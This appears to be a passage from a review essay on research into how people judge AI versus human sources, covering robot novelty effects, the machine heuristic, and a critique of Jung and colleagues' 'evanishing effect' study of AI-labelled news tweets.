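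Abendschein and colleagues argue that novelty could return after wearing off, because people also experienced it when they worked out what the kitten could do and showed it to friends. The evidence is limited, since the students described their original expectations six weeks later and a purring toy has little in common with a language model. But the distinction between novelty and belief matters for any study of new users. Researchers have not agreed how long the novelty of a robot lasts, and *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* (2025) acknowledges that even ten sessions over five weeks might not outlast it. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) cites a review in which only 5 of 96 human-robot studies involved more than one interaction per user.

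### Has AI become normal?

If repeated use weakens the stereotype, the label "AI" should matter less as more people use AI. Jung and colleagues think this may be happening. They showed 233 people a tweet that made an accurate or inaccurate factual claim, on the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the credibility, objectivity, bias and accuracy of what they saw, and said how much they agreed with the machine heuristic.

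The source made no overall difference to these ratings. People who agreed more strongly with the heuristic gave more favourable ratings, but ratings of the human and AI profiles differed only among the strongest believers. Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect". They suggest that people still recognise the labels but no longer consistently prefer either source.

The word "evanishing" implies a change over time, but the study measured people only once. Finding no difference in 2026 is evidence of change only if there was a difference before. *The effects of AI attribution source priming and story topic* (2026) describes earlier experiments on automated journalism with conflicting results. Results favoured the automated author in a 2014 experiment and the human in a 2018 one, while a 2020 experiment found mostly no difference. The 2020 result came two years before ChatGPT, so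 everyday use of chatbots can't explain it.

Source labels also still affect some judgements. *Label Over Logic?*, also from 2026, found that labels naming a human or an AI source significantly biased how people judged logical fallacies. Jung and colleagues had fewer than 120 people for each source, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Opposite reactions could also have cancelled each other out, as they did in the research on content moderation.

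The result for strong believers is what one would expect if the heuristic still operates. But Jung and colleagues had not planned the analysis that produced it, and unplanned analyses are more likely to turn up differences by chance. Participants who agreed more with the heuristic also gave better ratings overall, which is odd because half the participants were judging a human journalist. In the airline experiment, belief in the heuristic made a difference only to trust in the machine. Perhaps people now judge both sources by one standard, as Jung and colleagues suggest. Or the questions about the heuristic may have picked out people who tend to find any source credible.

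Even a real decline in the label's effect would not prove that using AI caused it. People may now assume that human journalists use AI themselves, in which case the two labels no longer describe very different ways of working. To find out whether AI has become normal, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with new participants every year or two, and ask them each time how much they use AI and how much of a journalist's work they think it does.
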